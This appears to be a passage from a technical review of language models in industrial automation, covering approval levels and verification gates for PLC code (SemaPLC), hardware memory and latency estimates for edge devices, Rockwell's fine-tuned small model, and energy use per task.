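An engineer can notice problems that the software has no rule for, such as a requirement that the request left out or a movement that would hit a fixture installed last month. People are much worse at spotting faults that last a single scan, like the late light in CycleBench, and they may stop reading closely after approving 50 good programs in a row.

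There is little evidence for using a second language model to approve actions. Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* compared ways of authorising actions in 1,080 simulated banking runs. The agent finished more tasks with simple structural checks than with either of two systems in which a language model judged the actions. This result is tentative because 47 of the runs had no known outcome.

The assistant from Kersting and Benndorf at Fraunhofer ties approval to the consequences of each step:

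| Level | What happens | Who starts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advisory | The assistant replies in text and calls no tools | The engineer asks a question |
| 2. Code generation | Code appears in the chat window | The engineer asks for code |
| 3. Compilation | The vendor's compiler returns its error messages | The engineer starts the compiler |
| 4. Deployment | The program goes onto the PLC | The engineer confirms |

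A mistake at the first two levels wastes the engineer's time, but a mistake at the fourth can move a machine. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most AI agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so it makes sense to put the strictest controls where severe failures can occur.

The ladder lacks a step between compilation and deployment. In the sample dialogue, the engineer deploys a program right after it compiles, so a logic error will reach the machine unless the engineer catches it by reading the program. That may be acceptable on a bench that sorts metal discs, but a production line would need a simulation before deployment, with level 4 locked until the program passes.

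### A gate that blocks unverified code

*SemaPLC*, built by the Chinese appliance maker Midea with the robot manufacturer KUKA, has such a lock. The software gives the language model the project's existing variables and function blocks, and the model writes the new logic. The model then uses a checklist to review the code against the requirement, compiles it, and runs it on a live software controller with forced inputs.

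The model can't mark its own work as finished. The software compares every reported pass with the log of tool calls, and treats a pass without a matching entry as unchecked. Any edit cancels all earlier passes, because even a changed starting value can disrupt several parts of a program. The software allows two repairs per check. If the program still fails, the software reports the task as incomplete and lists what remains unresolved.

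In one task, based on a description of a refinery, the controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The first version compiled but used a single value for both conditions, so when the system forced a low flow, the program returned 2,500. The model corrected the logic, and the new version went through the checks again.

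The researchers tested the system on 65 tasks that required new code inside an existing project. They scored behaviour from 0 to 100 by comparing outputs with those of a hidden reference program. Averaged over seven models, *SemaPLC* scored 52.2, compared with 31.4 for the best of three earlier systems. With one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they added the checks one at a time:

| Checks in use | Programs that compiled | Behaviour score | Model requests per task |
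|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 8.9 |
| Requirement review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 14.6 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 25.5 |
| Review, compiler and live run | 84.6% | 54.1 | 47.8 |

The live run barely changed the compile rate but raised the behaviour score by ten points, and it needed almost twice as many requests. Even with every check in place, 24.4% of the outputs examined had wrong values, and another 18.2% were missing. The researchers don't separate programs that passed the gate from those the system failed to complete, so these figures don't show how many faulty programs got through. They also scored each configuration only once, so small differences may be noise. KUKA now uses the system in its own engineering software, and several internal projects reported a 45% saving in PLC development time, though without a controlled comparison.

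### Does the choice of model still matter?

*SemaPLC* partly supports the idea that a plant with good checks around its model can pick the cheapest one. On the 117 standalone tasks, adding tools cut the gap between the best and worst of the seven models from 37.6 points to 14.6. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 34.2% to 67.5%, and GPT-5.5 from 71.8% to 82.1%. But on the project tasks, the full system still scored between 31.3 and 65.4 depending on the model, with GPT-5.5 highest. None of the seven is a small model, and nobody seems to have tested a tuned small model in this kind of system.

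If a check caught every error, the choice of model would affect only cost. The rules in the checker that Fares built for robot edits at AKE cover nearly everything that makes an edit correct, so a weaker model needs more attempts but ends up with much the same code.

Most checks miss some faulty programs, so the number that get through also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a check passes every correct program and stops 90% of the faulty ones. If the model is right half the time, 9% of the programs that pass are faulty, and it needs about 1.8 attempts for each program that passes. If it is right 80% of the time, 2.4% are faulty and it needs about 1.2 attempts.

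A check is also weaker when the model being checked helps to write it. In *SemaPLC* the same model interprets the requirement, writes the program and works out the test scenarios, so if it misreads the requirement, the program and the tests can be wrong in the same way. Fine-tuning may make this worse. In tests by Tang and colleagues, coding models scored 75.0% on following instructions before tuning and 45.1% after, and the tuned model in the Mitsubishi study could no longer explain its own code. Such a model may write good Structured Text and still be a poor choice for reviewing a requirement or acting on an error message. It would be safer to have the untuned parent model or an engineer write the tests.

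Checks can do the least to make up for a model's errors when the model sends commands to a running machine. A check can block a bad command but can't supply a good one, so the machine has to wait. The main reason to use a language model for this job is to handle unexpected events, for which engineers have also written the fewest rules. A plant comparing models for the job should test each one with its checks in place, on events kept out of training, and count both the wrong commands that got through and the times the machine had to wait.

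## Memory, hardware and response time on site

How long a machine waits for a command depends on the size of the model and the computer that runs it. With simple arithmetic, a plant can estimate how much memory a model needs and its shortest possible response time, and so rule out many combinations of model and computer before buying anything.

### How much memory a model needs

The weights take up

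memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per weight / 8

A model with 9 billion parameters needs 9 × 16 / 8 = 18 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, 9 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. By the same formula, the tuned model in the Mitsubishi study, which had 16 billion parameters in about 10 gigabytes, used about 5 bits per weight.

The computer also needs working memory for the text in use. For every token of input and output, it keeps intermediate results from each layer of the model so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each one stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 131 kilobytes per token, or about one gigabyte for 8,000 tokens of manual pages. If two people ask long questions at the same time, the computer needs separate memory for each.

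Loading a model can take more memory than running it. *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization* (2026) tested models on Nvidia's Jetson Orin boards, small computers built for machines and robots. On the smallest board, the Orin Nano, models that handle images and text kept running out of memory, probably because the software needs extra space while it converts the weights to fewer bits. A plant can often avoid this by converting the model on a larger computer and copying the finished file to the device.

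A mid-range board has room for more than one model. The trade site IIoT World suggests running a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters alongside a smaller one for camera images on a Jetson Orin NX with 16 gigabytes of memory. It estimates that the two would use less than 10 gigabytes together.

### What quantisation does to accuracy

A common four-bit format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale for each block. If the scale is 0.1, the computer stores a weight of 0.234 as the whole number 2 and reads it back as 0.2. Four bits allow only 16 different whole numbers, so rounding changes most weights slightly. Each scale takes 16 bits, which raises the average from 4 to 4.5 bits per weight and the size of the 9-billion-parameter model from 4.5 to about 5 gigabytes.

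The effect of lower precision on accuracy depends on the task. *Offline AI Modules* (2026) reports tests of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, at several precisions, on sorting short texts by topic. Google's Gemma 4 E2B did best in Nigerian Pidgin, where its accuracy stayed between 95.0% and 96.2% at every precision. Sorting by topic is easy, however, and small shifts in the weights rarely change the answer. IIoT World says that four-bit models lose more accuracy on code and complex reasoning and recommends eight bits for those tasks if memory allows, but it gives no measurements.

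Developers can reduce the quality lost to rounding by simulating it during training, so that the model learns weights that still work well once rounded. Google says this cut the loss in text prediction quality from four-bit storage by 54% for its Gemma 3 models.

No study of controller code seems to have tested the same tuned model at two precisions. A plant should therefore run its held-out test on the quantised file it will install, because the 16-bit version may score higher.

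### How long an answer takes

The time for one request is roughly

response time = waiting + input tokens × reading time per token + output tokens × writing time per token

Reading is fast because the computer can work on many input tokens at once. Writing is slow because each new token depends on the one before it, and the computer has to fetch all the weights from memory again for each token. Moving the weights usually takes longer than the calculation, which puts a ceiling on writing speed:

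tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / gigabytes read per token

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second. The Jetson Orin NX delivers 102 gigabytes per second, so a 4.5-gigabyte model can write at most 102 / 4.5 = 22.7 tokens per second. Each token takes at least 44 milliseconds, and a 40-token machine command takes at least 1.8 seconds. The PLC in Siemens' example would run 150 to 250 passes in that time.

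The formula explains why quantisation can make a model faster as well as smaller, since the computer moves fewer bytes for each token. The most common four-bit format was the fastest for all three models in *Offline AI Modules*. With the software used in *Rethinking Small VLM Quantization*, however, the board has to convert the weights back to a higher precision during the calculation, and this extra work can cancel the gain in speed.

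Real devices fall short of the ceiling set by memory bandwidth, sometimes by a lot. Rajashekar, Sharghivand and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Sustainability-Aware LLM Inference on Edge Clusters*, ran Gemma 3 1B on an 8-gigabyte Orin NX. At four bits the model takes up about half a gigabyte, so the ceiling is around 200 tokens per second, but they measured 61 milliseconds per token, or about 16 tokens per second. With very small models, the other work for each token takes longer than moving the weights.

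The measured response times were also longer than the formula predicts. For an average answer of 148 tokens, with the first token after 0.36 seconds, the formula gives 9.4 seconds, but the measured average was 13.1 seconds. A plant should time complete requests on the actual device and use the formulas only to rule out combinations that clearly won't work.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Only the active parameters of a mixture-of-experts model count in the speed formula. DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite, the base model in the Mitsubishi study, is such a model and uses about 2.4 of its 16 billion parameters for each token. With the 10-gigabyte version, the computer reads about 1.5 gigabytes per token, which limits speed on the Orin NX to 68 tokens per second. The limit for an ordinary model of the same size would be 10.

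This makes the design attractive for a device with plenty of slow memory. The advantage disappears if the model doesn't fit in memory, because the device then has to fetch some of the weights from disk.

### Long prompts and long answers

Industrial prompts can be long, since they may contain procedures, signal lists and pages from manuals. According to *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026), a Jetson Orin took about a millisecond or less to process each input token, while a server without a graphics processor took 17 to 22 milliseconds with models of 7 billion parameters. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would therefore take about two seconds or less on the Jetson and 34 to 44 seconds on the server. This makes an old control room server without a graphics processor a poor place to run a model that uses retrieval, even if the server has plenty of memory.

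Fine-tuning helps here by shortening the prompt. The prompt for the tuned model that wrote fault reports was more than 1,000 tokens shorter, which would save about a second on a Jetson and around 20 seconds on the server. Software can also keep the working memory for the fixed part of a prompt, so the computer processes only the new events each time.

Reasoning tokens cost far more time than long prompts. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) compares models on 150 general-knowledge questions on a Jetson AGX Orin, a larger board in the same family:

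| Model | Correct | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 2.5 s |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B (writes reasoning tokens) | 61.7% | 143.3 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.8% | 0.6 s |

Both Llama models generated 7 to 8 tokens per second, but the reasoning model wrote about 1,100 tokens per question and the plain one about 17. The reasoning model therefore took 141 seconds longer per question, and it answered about five more of the 150 questions correctly. Switching to Qwen2.5 7B improved accuracy by nearly as much and made the answers faster. Harder problems may justify the delay, but a machine can't wait two minutes before each command.

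A desktop graphics card is much faster than these boards. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, Parikka and Pieters (2025) connected a robot arm to StarCoder2, a code model with 15 billion parameters, used without fine-tuning. The model turned spoken instructions into short programs. Quantized to four bits, it fitted on a gaming card with 10 gigabytes of memory. Most of the 50 test commands took less than 1.5 seconds, and the slowest successful one took just over four seconds, not counting speech recognition.

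The model completed 39 of the 50 commands. Two of the failures were also slow because the model wrote very long programs, and a cap on output tokens would at least have limited the wait. When asked to press a red button, the model called a function that the robot didn't have.

### Several users on one device

When several people share a device, batching their requests gets through more work per hour but delays the start of each answer. Rajashekar and colleagues measured this with Gemma 3 12B on a workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory:

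| Requests per batch | Average wait for the first token | Time for the whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 s | 1,354 s |
| 4 | 12.1 s | 568 s |
| 8 | 24.0 s | 534 s |

Batching suits jobs that can run overnight, such as labelling old work orders. A device that sends commands to a machine should process those commands one at a time, or at least before any other work.

### Compared with a hosted model

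A large general model runs on much faster hardware, but each request has to cross the network and may wait in the provider's queue. Rajashekar and colleagues sent four prompts to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 Google model that newer ones have since replaced. It finished a logic puzzle and a 500-word story sooner than either local model. Its response time was worse on a one-line question about who painted the Mona Lisa, which they attribute to the overhead of sending and scheduling the request.

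Suppose the hosted model writes 100 tokens per second after a fixed delay, while the 9-billion-parameter model on the Orin NX writes 22.7 per second without a delay. The industrial software company iFactory estimates that cloud calls take 0.2 to 2 seconds. If that is the delay, the hosted model becomes faster once the answer exceeds a break-even length, which rises from 6 to 59 tokens as the delay grows. For a 40-token command, the faster model therefore depends on the network delay.

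iFactory also claims that models with 1 to 7 billion parameters answer in under 10 milliseconds on dedicated edge hardware. IIoT World, which repeats the estimate, notes that the company has published no independently verified case studies. The claim can't hold for a whole answer on a Jetson Orin NX, where a 7-billion-parameter model at four bits needs at least 38 milliseconds for one token. Even the smallest of three models in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift* (2026), with half a billion parameters, took 176 milliseconds or more to produce its first token on that board.

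There seem to be no published measurements of the queueing and outages a plant experiences with hosted models. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and failures of the plant's own internet connection add to that. An outage does the most harm when a production line is waiting for a command. A local device doesn't need an internet connection, but it can fail too, and a plant without a spare may wait longer for a replacement than for a provider to recover.

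To measure how quickly and reliably a hosted model responds, a plant could send it the same short request every few minutes for a month. It should look at the failures and the slowest 1% of answers, because the delays that stop a line don't show up in an average.

### Which tasks each option is fast enough for

The time limits in the table are from IIoT World, except those for the machine command and the control program. The other columns are estimates. For the Jetson, they assume the 9-billion-parameter model running at its maximum speed, with a 2,000-token prompt that takes two seconds to read. For the hosted model, they assume 100 tokens per second and a delay of 0.2 to 2 seconds.

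| Task and length of answer | Time allowed | Small model on a Jetson | Hosted large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop or safety interlock | Under 10 ms | Too slow | Too slow |
| Checking one camera image | 50–200 ms | Too slow | Too slow |
| Machine command, 40 tokens | As long as the machine can wait | 4 s | 0.6–2.4 s |
| Operator's question, 150 tokens | 1–3 s | 9 s | 1.7–3.5 s |
| Work order, 300 tokens | 5–30 s | 15 s | 3–5 s |
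| Short control program, 400 tokens | Minutes | 20 s | 4–6 s |

Response time is less of a problem for an operator's question than it looks in the table, because the text appears as the model writes it. The first words arrive after about two seconds, and the rest comes faster than most people read. For machine commands, a four-second delay is acceptable while a carrier sits at a pick-and-place point, but not while a part is moving towards a closed gate. Keeping the fixed part of the prompt in memory would cut the delay to about two seconds, and a workstation card would cut it further.

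Code generation becomes slow on a Jetson when the surrounding software sends the model many requests. The fullest version of *SemaPLC* needed about 48 requests per task, which would take about 16 minutes at 20 seconds each. A workstation or a hosted model is a better choice for that work.

### Rockwell Automation's small model

In November 2025, Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controllers, announced that it was fine-tuning a small model for FactoryTalk Design Studio, its software for programming controllers (Rockwell Automation, 2025). The base model is Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an open Nvidia model with 9 billion parameters, and the training data came from the software's existing assistant, Copilot. According to the company, the tuned model runs on operator panels, desktop computers and private servers, including ones with no outside connection.

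The memory claim is plausible, since the model needs about 5 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Rockwell also promised "instant responsiveness", which depends on the hardware and on how many tokens the model generates. On a device as fast as the Orin NX, a 40-token reply would take about two seconds, and 1,000 reasoning tokens would add 44 seconds. Rockwell mentions "early evaluations" in the announcement but gives no scores, test or comparison model.

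The assistant customers have today appears to be hosted. OEM Magazine's *Rockwell Automation’s FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* describes the original version as running on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Rockwell Automation's undated help page, *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, still refers to Azure OpenAI, mentions no local model, and says that Copilot can explain safety-related code but can't change it. Design Studio is web-based, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Release Notes* (August 2026). IIoT World says that Copilot "now runs" Nemotron on factory floors, but the only source it lists for this is Rockwell's own announcement.

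Since then, Rockwell has moved its local model to a different product. In October 2026 it introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, which links AI agents with its engineering software. Customers can use models that Rockwell hosts or connect their own, including open-weight models on site (Lagonsin, 2026, *Rockwell launches AI orchestration platform for factories*). The first version works with Studio 5000 Logix Designer, Rockwell's established programming software, but the connection to Design Studio is only planned.

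On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which a fine-tuned Nemotron model wrote PLC code offline, alongside Studio 5000, on an industrial computer with a graphics processor. The company didn't give the model's size. The software around the model blocks access to unapproved files and networks. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* (2026) notes that the companies published no results on code quality, response time or reliability, and gives the first quarter of 2027 as the expected start of Conductor sales.

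More than a year after the first announcement, Rockwell appears to have published no accuracy figures for its tuned model. Before relying on it, a customer could ask for a test on held-out projects, run at the numerical precision and on the computer that Rockwell would install, showing what share of programs compile, what share behave correctly, and how long each takes to generate.

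## Energy per task

The energy a computer uses is its power draw multiplied by the time it runs, so a slow device can use a lot of energy even if it draws little power. One watt for one second is a joule (J), and 3,600 J make a watt-hour (Wh).

Islam, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model*, measured energy per task with an external meter on three small boards. Each board ran a four-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the model answered about 39% correctly on every board.

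| Board | Average power | Time per question | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano (an older board) | 5.9 W | 19.2 s | 114 J |
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 8.0 W | 4.1 s | 33 J |
| Jetson Orin Nano, main processor only | 8.9 W | 3.9 s | 35 J |
| Jetson Orin Nano, graphics processor | 10.8 W | 0.57 s | 6 J |

The board with the lowest power draw used 18 times as much energy per question as the one with the highest. (The power column comes from dividing energy by time, because the paper's own column gives watt-hours per second under the heading of watts.)

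Most other studies use the graphics processor's built-in power sensor, which leaves out the rest of the computer. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that graphics processors typically account for over 60% of the total energy, so a figure for the graphics processor alone can leave out up to about 40%.

### The parts of the total

For a whole task, the energy is roughly

energy per task = requests × (reading + writing) × overhead + idle energy per day / tasks per day + training energy / tasks over the model's life

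Like response time, the energy a request uses depends on both reading the prompt and writing the answer. The number of requests matters as much as either phase, since the fullest version of SemaPLC sent about 48 requests for one control program. Overhead covers the rest of the computer, power losses and cooling. Johnson (2026), in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference*, estimates that overhead multiplies energy use by 1.5 in a large data centre, combining factors of 1.25 for the rest of the server and 1.2 for the building.

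The last two parts are fixed amounts that the plant spreads over its tasks. A computer that keeps a model ready draws power all night even if it receives no requests.

### Model width and length of text

A formula published in November 2026, the SIMPLE law, estimates the energy for reading and writing from a model's design. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, counted the calculations and memory accesses in a standard model and dropped the terms that made little difference. They then fitted four coefficients to measurements of 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each running on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. For *n* input tokens and *m* output tokens, the law is

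energy = θ₁ d² L n + θ₂ d L R (n m + m²/2) + (θ₀ + θ₃ d L) m

Here d is the model's width, meaning the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and L is the number of layers. R is the ratio of the working memory the model keeps for each token to that kept by older designs, so it is 1 for those designs and 1/4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The first term is the energy for reading the input, which is proportional to the number of layers and to the square of the width. The second is the energy for fetching the stored results for all earlier tokens each time the model generates a new one. The first output token requires results for n tokens and the last for almost n + m, for a total of about nm + m²/2. The third is a fixed amount of energy for each new token.

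For Llama 3.1 8B, the fitted coefficients give 0.018 J for each input token, 0.025 J for each output token, and 0.000034 J for each earlier token that a new one looks back at. The table applies them to three tasks with a prompt of 2,000 tokens:

| Task | Reading | Looking back | New tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine command, 40 tokens | 35.5 J | 2.8 J | 1.0 J | 39 J |
| Control program, 400 tokens | 35.5 J | 30.0 J | 9.8 J | 75 J |
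| The same program after 1,000 reasoning tokens | 35.5 J | 128.9 J | 34.5 J | 199 J |

Reading the prompt takes 90% of the energy for the machine command. Fine-tuning allows shorter prompts, which can save much of that energy. For a model with the same dimensions as the tuned Qwen2.5 7B that wrote fault reports, the law gives a saving of about 13 J per report.

Using software to delete words from the prompt is riskier. Johnson tested this on two hosted models and estimated the energy use. When the software cut prompts to 30% of their length, the average answer from DeepSeek-Chat grew from 21 tokens to 798, and the estimated energy use rose about 22-fold. Even cutting prompts to 70% of their length reduced the share of benchmark problems solved across both models from about 26% to 1.5%.

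Long inputs also increase the energy needed for each output token. The median request in a study of GitHub's coding agent had 68,000 input tokens and 247 output tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the law gives 1,788 J for such a request, or 669 J if the server has stored the results for 63,000 of the input tokens from earlier requests. Storing them saves energy only on processing the input, because the model still has to refer to the full text to generate each output token. If SemaPLC's 48 requests each took 669 J, one control program would take about 9 Wh. These estimates are extrapolations, since the longest input in the measurements was 4,096 tokens.

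Model size alone does not predict energy use well, even among small models. Averaged over all text lengths, Qwen2 1.5B produced 49 tokens per joule, while the older OPT 1.3B produced 21, mainly because OPT keeps six times as much working memory relative to its width.

The law's estimates differed from the measurements by 12% on average, and by 13% for models left out of the fitting. The law covers only the graphics processor and excludes mixture-of-experts models. The server in the measurements could process up to 1,024 requests at once, so the joules in the table apply to a very busy data-centre chip, and a workstation with one user needs far more energy for the same work.

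### Energy and parameter count

A small model saves less energy than its parameter count suggests. On a server with four H100 processors, Niu and colleagues found that going from 1 to 70 billion parameters within the Llama 3 family multiplied the energy per token by 7.3. Energy rose more slowly than the parameter count, although they describe it as rising faster. One likely reason for the slower rise is that a model with a billion parameters leaves much of an H100 unused, while the chip still draws a good deal of power.

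The number of parameters a model activates for each token indicates its energy use better than its total number of parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, which activates about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters, used roughly the same energy per token as an ordinary model with 8 billion.

Energy use follows model size more closely on modest hardware than in a data centre. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) tested small models on an RTX 4060 Ti, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Each model answered 15 prompts, from one-line questions to requests for a page of text, three times each. Qwen2.5 used 0.27 J per output token with 0.5 billion parameters, 1.17 J with 3 billion and 2.48 J with 7 billion. The largest version therefore had 14 times as many parameters as the smallest and used about nine times as much energy per token. A plant that runs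 a model on a small card for one user at a time would save more energy than a data centre by choosing a smaller model.

### Reasoning tokens

Whether a model writes reasoning tokens can matter more than its size. The same tests on the gaming card included models that can switch reasoning on or off:

| Model | Reasoning | Energy per output token | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | None | 0.27 J | 99 J |
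| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Off | 0.62 J | 319 J |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | On | 0.64 J | 2,244 J |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 2.48 J | 821 J |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Off | 1.87 J | 879 J |
| Qwen3.5 4B | On | 1.94 J | 3,590 J |

The energy per prompt rises 36-fold from the first row to the last. About a factor of seven comes from higher energy per token, and the rest from longer output. Reasoning hardly changes the energy per token, but it makes the model write many more tokens. With reasoning on, the 0.8B model used nearly three times as much energy as the 7B model that answered directly.

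Zähl and colleagues didn't score the answers, so their figures can't show whether the reasoning was worth the energy. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, scored the answers of two Llama models running on a workstation-class data-centre card. On computer science questions, the 1B model got 38% right when it answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 43% but used about 140 times as much energy. When both models answered directly, the 8B model got 56% right and used only 42% more energy than the 1B model. The ratio of 140 is high partly because a direct answer was a single token, and both models are now old.

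Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues similarly estimated that a smaller model would use more energy than a larger one to reach nearly the same accuracy in competition mathematics. They used published accuracy scores and energy estimates from their law. Qwen3-1.7B solved 46% of the problems, with about 11,900 tokens and an estimated 2,265 J per problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 44%, with about 8,100 tokens and an estimated 1,363 J per problem.

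A small model that needs long reasoning to get a task right may use more energy than a larger model that answers directly. Fine-tuning can avoid this where it trains the small model to give the right answer in a few tokens, as with machine commands or form fields.

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree uses less energy than reasoning when the answers are short. Wilhelm and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers from the 1B model, which raised energy use by 72% to 177%. Most of the computation probably went into processing the question, which the computer may need to do only once.

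### Why data centres use less energy per answer

The strongest energy argument against a local model is that a data-centre chip can serve many users at once. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) splits the energy of a request into calculation and moving data from memory. On an H100, one arithmetic operation takes about 0.52 trillionths of a joule, and fetching one bit from the chip's main memory takes 11.68 trillionths. The paper assumes six operations per parameter for each token, so the calculation for one token takes about 0.025 J in a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. Fetching all the weights once takes about 1.5 J, 60 times as much.

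Fetching the model's weights takes 1.5 J per token when the chip processes a single request. When it processes 64 requests together, it fetches the weights once for all of them, so the energy falls to 0.023 J per token for each request. A plant with one user at a time does not get this saving.

The measurements fit this explanation. On the gaming card, Qwen2.5 7B used 2.48 J per output token. For a model of the same dimensions, with a one-sentence question and an answer of similar length, the SIMPLE law gives about 0.022 J on a full H100, roughly a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough because the gaming card used weights with fewer bits and the law's figure is an estimate. But the energy used by cooling and the rest of the server is far too small to make up the difference.

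Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same models on local and data-centre chips and compared accuracy per joule, the share of queries answered correctly divided by the average energy per query. When each chip handled one query at a time, an Nvidia B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule as an Apple M4 Max, the chip in a well-equipped desktop. Another data-centre chip, SambaNova's SN40L, achieved 6.5 to 7.4 times as much as the M4 Max. Serving 64 queries at once on cloud hardware multiplied accuracy per joule by 11 to 20. If that gain multiplies the B200's advantage, the B200 would be 18 to 46 times as efficient as the M4 Max. These figures cover only the chips, and software readings of power can be off by 10% to 15%.

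Outside overnight jobs, a plant rarely has dozens of requests waiting at the same moment, so it can seldom match these savings.

### A small local model against a large hosted one

Those comparisons use the same model on different hardware. A plant usually compares a small model on site with a much larger one in a data centre, where the difference in model size can outweigh the difference in hardware.

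Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared two systems in a simulation of 80.2 million queries over 24 hours. One sent every query to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on an Nvidia H200 that processed 16 queries at a time. The other used a router, software that chooses a model for each query. The router sent queries that a small model could answer to one of four models with up to about 20 billion parameters, and the rest to Qwen3-235B. Each small model ran on an M4 Max that processed one query at a time.

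| Router | Energy saved |
|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 80.4% |
| Chooses correctly 80% of the time | 64.3% |
| Chooses correctly 60% of the time | 48.4% |

In the simulation, the router sent the queries it misjudged to the large model, so mistakes wasted energy without lowering answer quality. A real router will sometimes send a hard query to a small model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models, since the local hardware was less efficient. Running the same models in the data centre would probably save even more. If energy is the only concern, a plant's best option may be to have a provider host its tuned small model on a shared server, but it would lose the benefits of keeping the model on site.

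According to Johnson's summary, Luccioni and colleagues measured 88 models on 10 tasks in 2023 and also found that models tuned for one task were significantly more energy-efficient than general-purpose generative ones. There seems to be no public comparison of the energy used by a tuned small model and a hosted large one on the same industrial task.

### Idle draw and the break-even point

A local computer has to make up for the energy it uses while waiting. Suppose a box draws 10 W when idle, or 240 Wh a day. If a query takes 0.05 Wh on the box and 0.3 Wh in the cloud, each query saves 0.25 Wh. The box breaks even at 240 / 0.25 = 960 queries a day. In general,

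break-even queries per day = idle energy per day / (cloud energy per query − local energy per query)

Measured values give a less favourable result. The gaming card drew 12 to 26 W when idle with a model loaded, or 288 to 624 Wh a day. For the cloud, Johnson quotes Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median text prompt to Gemini. The table uses that figure and counts only local energy above idle draw, to avoid counting idle energy twice.

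| Model on the gaming card | Idle energy per day | Extra energy per prompt | Prompts per day to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 438 Wh | 0.02 Wh | About 2,000 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 454 Wh | 0.09 Wh | About 2,900 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 478 Wh | 0.19 Wh | About 9,500 |
| Qwen3.5 4B with reasoning | 433 Wh | 0.85 Wh | Never |

The 7B model would have to run for about 18 hours a day to break even. The table also leaves out the energy used by the rest of the computer. If a desktop that idles at 50 W in total runs only the 3B model, the break-even point rises to about 7,800 prompts a day.

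The cloud figure is the least reliable number in this comparison. Google's median prompt is probably an everyday question, and a request to write a control program could use many times more energy. Johnson notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published no detailed figures. Islam and colleagues quote an older International Energy Agency estimate of 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT query, at which the 7B model would break even at fewer than 180 prompts a day. The local figures also go out of date quickly. In the Stanford measurements, accuracy per joule on local hardware improved 18-fold between 2023 and 2025, through both better models and better chips.

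A low-power board affects energy use more than a smaller model does. The Jetson Orin Nano drew 10.8 W while answering questions, so even if it answered them all day, it would use only about 260 Wh. About 1,080 Gemini prompts use the same amount of energy. But a board this small suits only simple jobs, and the model it ran in the test got most of its questions wrong.

Fifty engineers who each ask 20 questions a day send 1,000 requests, too few to break even on the gaming card. A machine that needs a command every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. The engineers could still save energy by running the model on a workstation that is on anyway, because only the extra idle draw counts. Switching the computer off outside working hours also helps. For a user who asks 100 questions a day, Zähl and colleagues put the difference between the most and least efficient models at 6.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.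 The idle card alone would use 105 to 228 kWh if it stayed on all year.

These amounts are small for a factory. At 1,000 prompts a day, the card with the 7B model would use about 670 Wh, as much as a one-kilowatt motor uses in 40 minutes. Electricity will rarely be a deciding factor in the budget, although it matters more on a battery-powered vehicle.

### Training energy

In services with many users, running a model takes up to 90% of its lifetime energy, according to estimates such as the one Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues cite. At a single plant, training can take the larger share. Chebbi and Kolade's full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model took about six days on four data-centre processors, or about 230 kWh at an assumed 400 W each. A plant that sends 200 queries a day for three years makes 219,000 queries, so training adds about 1 Wh to each, several times what the query itself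 uses on the gaming card.

A LoRA run on a few thousand examples uses much less energy. Ten hours on a card drawing 300 W, for example, would take 3 kWh, or 0.014 Wh per query, and each retraining would add to that. Writing the examples with a large model can take more energy than the training. For their car-repair model, Kumar and colleagues at Hitachi spent about 17 times as many GPU-hours on expanding the text as on training.

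Large general models took far more energy to train. Johnson quotes an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model. Over 10 billion requests, that would be 0.13 Wh each. Open-weight base models also took energy to train, but that energy is spread across all the companies that download them. An equipment vendor can spread the energy for fine-tuning in the same way. If a vendor tunes one model for 1,000 plants, the 1 Wh per query in the full fine-tuning example falls to 0.001 Wh.

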